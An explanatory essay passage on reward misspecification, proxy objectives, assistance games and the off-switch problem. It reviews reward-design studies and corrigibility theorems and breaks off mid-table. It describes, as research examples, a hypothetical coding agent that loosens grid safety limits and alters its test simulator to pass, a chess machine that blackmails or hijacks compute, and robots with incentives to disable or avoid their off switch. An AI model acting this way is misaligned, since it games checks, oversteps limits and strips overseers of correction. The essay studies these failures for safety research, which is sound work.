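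Each participant had an hour to train a version of Singh and colleagues' simulated animal, which lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and can't eat while thirsty. Booth and colleagues told participants the true objective, which was the number of steps out of 200 that the animal wasn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The ten whose agents performed best would each get an extra $10.

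With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards made the right behaviour optimal. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | -1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | -0.35 | 1 |

The animal earns the most reward under this ranking by standing at the water and drinking forever, because it gets 0.3 at every step without having to find food, even though the ranking looks sensible. Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was by itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

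Booth and colleagues then tested whether people had fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm. They retrained the animal on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if a discarded reward produced at least 4 more hunger-free steps per episode with any of the three. This was true for 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. One participant discarded a reward that produced about 28 hunger-free steps per episode with one of the algorithms and submitted one that produced 0.2.

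That is a broad definition of overfitting, since it could count a participant as overfitting even if they chose the best reward for their own algorithm, which was all the task required. But a larger computer experiment also found that good rewards often don't transfer. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well one algorithm learned from them, then changed a single setting and ranked them again. The correlations between rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. A published reward may therefore work badly for another team that uses it.

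The participants had only an hour and a toy problem, and experienced engineers might do better. But Booth and colleagues had given them a complete objective, which real designers seldom have. They could have entered it as the reward, with 1 for each state without hunger and 0 for the others. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from that reward, but 97% of the participants added rewards of their own.

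### When an omission becomes costly

An incomplete objective can do more good than harm, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it eventually does more harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the robot keeps raising the proxy as much as it can.

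They prove that the person's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes, under two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set, for every level of utility.)
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

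The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. It holds whenever each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, increasing an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Suppose a taxi's passenger values speed, $x$, and comfort, $y$, which can add up to at most 4. The passenger's utility is:

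$$U(x, y) = 20 - 2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$$

The designer rewards only speed, and the taxi gives up one point of comfort for each point of speed.

| Speed (the proxy) | Comfort | Passenger's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 18.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 19.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 18.94 |
| 6 | -2 | 15.98 |
| 8 | -4 | 4.00 |
| 10 | -6 | -44.00 |

At first the proxy works, because a slow taxi has more comfort than the passenger needs. After the second row, the passenger loses more from each further point of speed than they gain. The outcome also depends on how low comfort can fall. If it can't fall below 0, the passenger ends up exactly where they started, but if it can fall to -6, they end up far worse off.

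Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but can include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two the designer picks, true utility ends up lower than it started.

The theorem depends on attributes competing for resources. If a taxi could make the ride more comfortable without giving up anything else, it would gain nothing by making the passenger uncomfortable. The theorem also describes the end point of optimisation, and a real system may stop much earlier. For example, the proxy would serve a designer very well if the designer could stop the taxi at the second row.

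### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the designer of a sufficiently capable agent would have to specify an impractically large amount to make a fixed objective safe.

In the model, an unknown true reward gives every outcome a number between -1 and 1. The designer supplies some information about this reward, in code or as examples of human choices, and that information determines a proxy. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. "Consequentialist" means that the proxy scores only outcomes, so the model doesn't cover an agent that learns to copy human actions.

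Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by reference to two agents. The first knows nothing, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor, and is useless but harmless. The second is highly capable but has an arbitrary objective, so it might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They set a safety threshold, $V^\dagger$, between the values of the outcomes these agents produce, and call any outcome valued below it catastrophic.

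Their main theorem gives the least information a proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p} \, D\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, q\right)$$

Here $I$ is the information in bits, and $q$ is the value of the best arbitrary objective plus half the standard deviation of its results. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. $D$ is large when the threshold is far above $q$, which roughly means that safe outcomes are rare and it takes many bits to pick one out. For each outcome, a capable agent aiming for it has some chance of bringing it about, and $p$ is the highest of these chances, averaged over possible environments. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer needs something like a million safe outcomes on the list, because the agent probably can't achieve any particular one of them.

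With a threshold of 0.5 and $q = 0.001$, the divergence is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs, and they suggest that describing one might take terabytes. A description of millions or billions of outcomes would then be prohibitively long. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on these rough estimates as well as on the theorem.

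The theorem also makes the strong assumption, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that people dislike one broken vase therefore gives the agent no information about the next vase. Human preferences are far more regular than this. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They argue that the bound can stay just as high, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work, and these seem the most promising place to look for a way around their result.

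In this model, the agent is dangerous because it is competent. The example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power outages and checks whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A less competent agent would struggle to get even one change accepted.

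Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited capability can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. If some uninformed policies are better than others, then however little information the designer supplies, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimisation does better than the agent that knows nothing. The taxi does best at an intermediate speed for much the same reason. But the theorem shows only that a good stopping point exists, not how to find it.

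In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the same researchers revise the reference points. The upper one is now the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, $V^{\emptyset}$. The lower one, $V^{\perp}$, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. (Formally, it is independent of the true reward and has the shortest possible description as a computer program.) Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, between 0 and 1, if:

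$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

In a simple grid world, the calculated value is about 7.8 without the agent and 0 for unrelated events, so a result of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. In the building game Minecraft, the lower reference point might be a world with random blocks where a player's city used to be. This is much worse for the player than leaving the city alone, but better than having a malicious agent replace it with buildings the player hates.

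The definition separates disappointing results from disastrous ones, though it can't be used to predict which agents will cause a catastrophe. The circling boat was only disappointing, because nobody lost anything they already had. A robot that breaks a vase does some harm, but not a catastrophic amount.

### Contracts have gaps too

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's reward with a contract, since both are meant to get one party to act on another's behalf. A complete contract would specify what the worker gets for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long considered such contracts routinely impossible to write. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

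Contracts and reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Nobody can think of every circumstance, and writing down the ones they do think of takes time and money. A designer also can't reward something that no known method can teach a machine to recognise, just as a court can't enforce a term it can't verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

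Contracts work even though their written terms are incomplete, because law and custom fill the gaps. A mover paid by the box will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot guided only by a reward for moving boxes would have none of these reasons to avoid the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that any robust solution must give machines access to similar outside norms. A fixed rule against disturbing things wouldn't be enough, because if the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, the mover should probably knock over the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients.

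They also draw a lesson from research on pay by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Likewise, if the designer of an automated taxi can measure its speed well but its courtesy to other drivers badly, it may be better to reward speed less strongly.

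The comparison is limited because a worker has interests before signing a contract, while a machine may not have any. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict appears as soon as the machine's stated reward differs from what people want. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) still uses the comparison, describing poorly defined objectives as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the risk that someone acting for another person won't serve that person's interests.

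### Repairing the objective along the way

People often leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. Engineers can treat an objective the same way, and some evidence supports doing so. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, probably because the designers had already caught any by trial and error. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

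Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated correction can work even with an incomplete proxy. The designer checks the robot at regular intervals and can change the proxy or switch the robot off. Each new proxy covers the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the taxi example, an extra bit of speed is at first worth 16 times as much as the same amount of comfort. The designer can safely reward speed until an extra bit of either is worth 2 points, then switch the taxi off at the best possible result.

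This guarantee holds only if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, and does not interfere with the corrections. Research on machines that are uncertain about their objective tries to give them a reason to accept correction. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The person must also know which attributes matter most at each moment and recognise when something they care about is getting worse, though they don't have to write down a complete objective.

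Better design methods could reduce the number of corrections needed. Knox and colleagues suggest, for example, measuring everything in money so that designers no longer have to invent weights. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.6 million per statistical life.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, offer a more complete procedure, meant for people who aren't experts:

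1. List the task's objectives and keep asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", for example. Then find something measurable for each basic objective.
2. Draw a diagram of which measurements affect which others, and choose the cheapest set that accounts for all of them.
3. Ask someone to choose between pairs of imaginary outcomes, and use the answers to set the weights.

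The third step is efficient because each question is chosen to rule out about half the remaining possibilities. Suppose a taxi's reward has only two terms, time and cost, and a minute is worth between $0 and $10.24 to the passenger. If the passenger would pay $51.20 to save ten minutes, a minute is worth at least $5.12. Ten questions like this narrow the value to a one-cent range.

The procedure should help with wrong weights, such as the tiny crash penalties in the driving papers. It is less likely to catch omissions, because the questions in the third step compare only the measurements left after the first two. Shi and Knox assume that every basic objective has measurable stand-ins, but some of these will be poor. For avoiding collisions, they suggest peak acceleration or jerk, a sudden change in acceleration. A car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian may score worse on these measures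 than one that hits the pedestrian at low speed. They recommend using several measurements that are hard to cheat on at once. They report no experiments, so it is still unknown whether non-experts would write better rewards this way.

Repeatedly repairing an objective works when a failure shows up in testing, or at least while people can still correct it easily. The boat's failure clearly met this condition. Failures were harder to notice for participants in Booth and colleagues' study, because many of their rewards failed only when food and water were in opposite corners. Each training run had a one-in-three chance of using that layout, so someone who trained the minimum of three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing it.

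Correcting an objective is least reliable when the agent's behaviour also hides the failure. In the electricity example, outages fall and the software passes its tests, so the operators have no reason to change the objective until there is a blackout.

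## The fourth edition drops the assumption of a known objective

People can correct a faulty objective only if they notice the fault and the machine lets them act on it. In the fourth edition of their textbook (Pearson, April 2020), Russell and Norvig propose machines that treat their knowledge of the objective as incomplete from the start.

Earlier editions defined the goal of AI as building systems that try to maximise expected utility, with the designers supplying the objective. In the preface to the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig write that they "no longer assume that the objective is fixed and known" by the system. The system may be uncertain what the people it works for really want, so it has to learn what to maximise and behave acceptably in the meantime.

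| | First edition (1995) | Fourth edition (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the measure starts | With an outside authority | In the mind of the designer or the users |
| Is it settled before the agent starts? | Yes | Not necessarily; the agent may have to learn it |
| Warning about bad measures | A footnote about dirt | A main theme of the opening chapter |
| What a rational agent does | Maximises its expected score on the measure | The same |

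The last row matters because the definition of a rational agent is almost unchanged and is still quoted on its own. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), a law article, opens with the fourth edition's version beside the legal definition of an agent. A lawyer who read only that sentence would not learn that the textbook no longer assumes the performance measure is known.

### The standard model

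Russell and Norvig call the older approach the standard model, in which people give a machine a fully specified objective and the machine optimises it. They find the same pattern in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics. They think the standard model has been a useful guide since the field began but is probably not the right model in the long run.

The standard model suits chess and finding the shortest path because those tasks have a built-in objective, which driving lacks. A car whose only objective was safety would stay in the garage, since every road carries some risk from other drivers and failing equipment. Somebody has to decide how much risk a faster trip is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for the passenger's sake. The first edition's taxi faced similar trade-offs, which an unnamed authority was supposed to settle.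 The fourth edition expresses doubt that anyone can answer such questions reliably in advance.

For most of AI's history, a wrong objective did little harm. Researchers worked in laboratories and simulators, where they could reset the system, correct the objective and try again. Resetting a deployed system does not undo the harm it has already done, and Russell and Norvig add that a more intelligent system will do more harm. A reset also requires people to be able to stop the machine, and a capable machine with a fixed objective may have reason to prevent that.

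Even chess stops being a safe example if the machine can act beyond the board. It might hypnotise or blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking, or hijack extra computing power. Russell and Norvig call this behaviour "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective", not a sign of unintelligence or insanity. A footnote cites a chess book of 1561 that advises players to seat their opponents facing the sun. The example is imaginary, and a program that can only output moves can't bribe anyone. But as with the vacuum cleaner that couldn't drop dirt, the objective looks complete only until the machine gains an action that its designer left out.

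Russell and Norvig's remedy for Wiener's problem is to build machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are, rather than machines with a definite purpose put into them. But they admit that almost all the technical material in the book still follows the standard model. They point to early results in three of the 28 chapters, and elsewhere they mostly assume that someone can specify the measure correctly. The fourth edition therefore changes the field's stated aim much more than the methods it teaches. That may be the honest course for a textbook, since few methods for the new aim existed.

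Russell had made the case to general readers a few months earlier in *Human Compatible* (2019), which sets out three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The textbook adopts this approach in more cautious language.

### Assistance games

The mathematical version of the proposal is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it up for two players, a person and a robot, who share one reward function:

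$$R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a prior, a probability for each possible value, and updates it by watching the person act. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, the robot can't observe the reward it is trying to maximize.

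Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, would not be enough by itself. A robot that inferred a person's desire for coffee and adopted it would want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have some. The standard method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but the person might teach the robot better by demonstrating or explaining.

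Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to illustrate the value of teaching. A person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 points to the person and a staple 0.48, and the robot initially considers every balance of value between the two equally likely.

| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
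|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would do better to make two paperclips, but that choice would suggest a strong preference that the person doesn't have. Making one of each gives up 0.04 points and gains 3.2 from the robot's response. The person teaches and the robot learns because they share the reward, without instructions to do so.

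Researchers had mostly solved assistance games on small grids with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the approach to an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, which removes one reason to dismiss these games as toy problems. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a variant in which the assistant and the person play repeatedly. After each round, the assistant learns what reward its action earned, which it couldn't observe in the original game. It never learns the preference behind that reward, so it can't work out what a different action would have earned.

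### A written reward as evidence

Designers will go on writing reward functions, and a robot can learn from those too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers write a reward with certain environments in mind and tend to choose one that leads to good behaviour there. The robot then gives each candidate set of weights $w$ a probability:

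$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde{\phi})}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

The written weights are $\tilde{w}$, and $\tilde{\phi}$ lists how much of each feature the robot encounters when it follows those weights in the training environment. $P(w)$ is the prior, $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $Z(w)$ corrects for candidate weights that would give any behaviour a high score.

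In the experiments, a robot crosses a map to reach a target, preferring dirt to grass. The training map has no lava, but lava covers 5% of the test map. Because the robot never meets lava in training, the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero, and the weight a candidate reward gives lava has no effect on that candidate's probability. A reward with a huge lava penalty explains the designer's choice as well as one with no penalty, so the robot can detect that the written reward gives no information about lava.

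The robot still has to act on what it has detected. Suppose a short route over lava scores 5 points before counting the lava, a detour scores 3, and the lava might be worth -10, 0 or 10 points with equal probability. The short route averages 5 points, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it, as it would if it ignored the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. In that case the short route scores -5, so the robot takes the detour.

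Robots that planned cautiously in this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method was reliable when sensors identified each type of terrain. It also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the robots that took the reward literally. The cautious robots had to infer the reward from these labels instead of the raw measurements, which was harder.

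A robot that plans for the worst would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. The method also requires the intended reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidate rewards. The experiments used small grid worlds with simple rewards, so they demonstrate the idea more than they test it.

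### Why an uncertain machine would defer

A machine that can ask people what they want also has a reason to accept their answer, including an order to stop. *Human Compatible* presents the off-switch problem as the core of controlling intelligent systems, and illustrates the argument with a robot that might book an expensive hotel for a busy person. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through the calculation.

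The robot doesn't know how much the person would like the hotel. It considers every utility $u$ from -40 to 60 equally likely, so each one-point interval has probability 1/100. Booking at once has an expected utility of:

$$\int_{-40}^{60} \frac{u}{100}\, du = \frac{60^2 - 40^2}{200} = 10$$

Doing nothing is worth 0, so a robot with only these two options would book. Alternatively, it can propose the booking and wait. If the person would like the hotel, they approve and the robot books it. If they would dislike it, they switch the robot off, and the result is worth 0. Deferring replaces the negative part of the range with zero:

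$$\int_{-40}^{0} \frac{0}{100}\, du + \int_{0}^{60} \frac{u}{100}\, du = \frac{60^2}{200} = 18$$

The 8-point advantage is the harm that the person's veto prevents. If the range ran from -60 to 40 instead, booking would be worth -10, and the robot's best alternative to deferring would be to do nothing. Deferring would be worth 8, because the person could approve a good booking that the robot would otherwise reject.

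*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result that if the person approves an action exactly when it is good for them, deferring to them is never worse than the robot's other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The argument depends on a link between the switch and the person's interests. If the switch shut the robot down at random 40% of the time, deferring would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, and the robot would do better to disable it. Uncertainty about the world can't create this link. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that are unsure what state the world is in but have a fixed reward. If shutdown earns nothing and even catastrophes earn some reward, such an agent loses reward by accepting shutdown, however little it knows about its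 surroundings.

### When the advantage disappears

Deferring gains nothing if the robot is certain that the action is good, and little if it is nearly certain. A small chance of error by the person, or of the robot misunderstanding them, can then outweigh the benefit. Suppose the person's answer comes through wrong with probability $\epsilon$, whether they like the hotel or not. For a range from -10 to 90, deferring is worth:

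$$0.9(1-\epsilon)(45) + 0.1\,\epsilon\,(-5) = 40.5 - 41\epsilon$$

Neth calculates that the robot stops deferring when $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%, because booking at once is worth 40. The same method gives the other rows.

| Possible utilities | Act at once | Defer | Advantage | Error rate that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| -10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
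| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Any error makes deferring worse |

Asking a question can also interrupt a busy person. If the interruption is as bad for them as losing one point, the robot should still ask in the first row but not in the second.

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. They also find that designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty gives the robot more reason to defer but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of available actions.

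"The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges a gap in its model, which makes the person at the switch the robot's only source of information about the objective. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and only then decide whether to act.

### Other reasons to accept a switch

Russell and Norvig say in their opening chapter that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". As a statement about machines in general, this is wrong. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, because a robot facing the second row of the table with a 2% error rate is uncertain but, by its own estimate, still shouldn't defer. It isn't necessary either, since a designer could reward a machine for shutting down on request, or build it to always obey the command.

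The sentence is easier to defend as a summary of a calculation later in the book, where a robot cares only about the person's utility and the person judges correctly. Certainty does remove the incentive in that model. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the "only if" half to people who make mistakes and finds that uncertainty is still necessary for deference in its model.

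The alternatives also have defects. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a machine with a large reward for shutting down will shut down even when it is working properly. Another approach makes the machine indifferent to shutdown by compensating it for whatever it loses. But that machine would still avoid situations in which people can press the button if it gained even slightly by doing so. Uncertainty about the objective is one of several reasons for a machine to accept shutdown, and it has the advantage of also leaving the machine a reason to work.

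### A wrong prior

Carey's main objection concerns programming errors. In one game, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's code turns the -50 into 54.

A robot with the error expects either 2 or 54 points from the risky option. Both are more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the person recommends. The robot is uncertain what the person wants, but it sees no possibility that the action is bad, which puts it in the last row of the table above. It therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2 points, the average would be 1.9 - 2.5 = -0.6.

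Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. If the robot's code forces it to obey the shutdown command, however, the person can order the safe option and stop the robot if it disobeys, which earns the person an average of 0.9 points. Carey concludes that designers should rely on one small, carefully verified shutdown module rather than on getting the entire prior right. This is good engineering advice, but Carey also shows that the losses return if the robot can find a route that avoids the button. A cautious designer would therefore want a good prior as well as a hard-coded switch, because a good prior removes the robot's motive to get around the switch.

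Neth also argues that specifying a correct prior over rewards may be just as hard as specifying a correct reward, the job assistance games were supposed to spare designers. A robot that overrules a probable mistake can be defended as doing what the person would want, but this defense depends on the robot having a reasonable prior. In an example Neth takes from *Human Compatible*, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it assigns a high enough probability to people accepting this, and some probability to misreading their answer, it won't ask them.

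Deference can be less fragile than the 1.2% threshold suggests, because the worst outcome in that example is only mildly bad. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of being worth 50 points and a 1% chance of being worth -1,000. Acting at once is worth 39.5 points and deferring 49.5, so the robot should still defer unless the error rate exceeds about 17%. A prior that includes possible disasters therefore gives the robot a robust reason to ask, and designers may find it easier to include them than to say exactly how bad each one is. This doesn't answer Neth completely, since a designer can still leave out the disaster that matters.

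Both sides accept that the proof depends on its conditions. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee a safe response to shutdown requests in assistance games. Two of them are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes the usual assumption that the person and the robot both know the prior. None of these conditions is easy to check for an actual product and its owner.

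### From equations to trained systems

The deference calculation assumes a robot that already cares about the person's utility and has sensible doubts about what that utility is, but it doesn't cover how to produce one. A modern neural network's behaviour emerges from training, and engineers don't write a prior over human preferences into the network. Neth observes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Exact updating of probabilities is also computationally intractable in general. It can sometimes be rational for an agent that might update wrongly to refuse free information, so the value of asking, which the calculation assumes, is no longer guaranteed.

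Inverse reward design is a partial answer, because it derives the right uncertainty about the reward from the environments in which the designer tested it. But it also needs a list of candidate rewards, and its designers demonstrated it only on grids. Another approach is to train for the behaviour directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a mechanism, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown. If it works, the system accepts correction because training favoured that disposition, and it need not calculate anything about the person's utility.

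The theory would then be more a standard for judging trained systems than a blueprint for building them. Systems would be judged on whether they ask when the stakes are high and their information is poor, and whether they stop when someone tells them to. Engineers can test for this behavior without finding a prior inside the network. But a system might pass because it had learned to behave well in tests, and the mathematics of assistance games can't rule that out.

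### Whose preferences, and which ones?

An assistance game assumes that the person has a fixed $\theta$, which gives every outcome a value. This brings back von Neumann and Morgenstern's demanding assumption that people can rank everything. A person's actual preferences may have gaps or contradictions, or may change, perhaps because of something the machine did. If a robot could make its owner easier to please, it could score well without being more helpful.

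Russell and Norvig name two such difficulties. People's preferences are hard to infer from their choices because the mind that links the two is complicated, and people may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group. The original assistance game has only one person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left groups with competing objectives to later work.

Deference is also harder when a robot serves more than one person. Suppose a robot is about to book a restaurant for two people, and the choice is worth 30 points to one and -20 to the other. If the two count equally, the booking is worth 10. The first person would let the robot proceed and the second would switch it off, so the outcome depends on who holds the switch. Learning more about their preferences wouldn't settle this, because the robot already knows them exactly. Somebody has to choose a rule for weighing one person's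 preferences against another's.

A defender of the assistance game can fairly reply that the standard model has the same problem in a less visible form. A taxi company that sets one number as the penalty for annoying other drivers has also weighed people against each other, without asking them. The assistance game at least treats the passengers' and drivers' wishes as facts to find out, but it doesn't establish how to combine them.

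### Where the objective is now

The objective still comes from outside the machine. Russell and Norvig say that machines have no desires or preferences of their own, and that the performance measure exists at first in the mind of the designer or the users. In the 1995 edition, an authority had to work out what measure people had in mind and fix it before the agent started work. In the fourth edition, the machine is no longer certain of the objective and does part of that job itself.

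In one sense the machine's objective is still fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues specify that the robot always aims to maximise the person's reward, and only its beliefs about that reward change. The first edition's news-reading agent, which had to learn what each customer found interesting, already worked a little like this. The designer of an assistance game also chooses the person whose reward counts, the possible values of $\theta$, the prior over them, and how to interpret behaviour as evidence. These choices replace the numbers in the old reward function, and a mistake in any of them can be as hard to notice as a missing crash penalty.

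The theorem by Marklund and colleagues concerns how much a designer must tell an agent with a fixed objective before it starts work. An assistance game gives people more time, because they can keep supplying information while the machine operates, and the machine has a reason to seek it. Coverage can therefore improve with use, which wasn't possible for the circling boat, but only within the set of possible objectives that the designer allowed. If every candidate reward for a taxi omits comfort, the taxi won't learn to brake gently, however long it observes its passengers' discomfort.

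## Can a single reward signal express every goal? Results since 2021

Every candidate objective in an assistance game is a reward function, so if no reward function can express a particular goal, adding candidates won't help. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis implies that a reward function can express every goal. Results since 2021 show when this is true, which depends on what counts as a goal and how much of the past the reward can take into account.

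### The case for one number

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of a single numerical reward. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead thieves. The single goal explains why the squirrel needs each ability and how the abilities fit together.

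The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for a win and -1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and then struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them together and discovered new opening sequences. The same method worked for chess and shogi.

Silver and colleagues think that almost any reward would lead an agent to develop sophisticated abilities, given a rich enough environment. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company. They distinguish this claim about abilities from the reward hypothesis, which is about goals. Even if they are right, a designer still has to find a reward that matches the intended goal, because a capable agent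 could otherwise pursue something the designer doesn't want.

Silver and colleagues claim only that a single number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of aims and different attitudes to risk. A person can also supply the reward directly, which covers aims that people recognise when they see them but can't define. Silver and colleagues prefer the general problem of maximising a single reward to special problems with several objectives, because a method that solves the general problem also solves its special cases.

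### A menu that no step-by-step reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate choosing a task from expressing it. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and writes a reward for a learning agent, Bob. Her task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
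- an ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions

The reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if those policies all earn the same return from the starting state and every other policy earns less. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

Their clearest example has two states and two actions. Suppose a kitchen robot cooks lunch and dinner in turn, and can make fish or pasta at each meal. Its owner wants one of each every day and doesn't mind the order. A policy is a fixed daily menu. Let $L_F$ and $L_P$ be the total reward over the whole run for making fish or pasta at lunch, and $D_F$ and $D_P$ the totals for dinner. Both acceptable menus have to reach the best possible total, $M$:

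$$L_F + D_P = M, \qquad L_P + D_F = M$$

The two unacceptable menus use the same four numbers, so together they also earn $2M$:

$$(L_F + D_F) + (L_P + D_P) = 2M$$

They can't both earn less than $M$. With $L_F = 3$, $L_P = 1$, $D_F = 5$ and $D_P = 3$, for example, the robot does best by making fish twice:

| Lunch | Dinner | Acceptable? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
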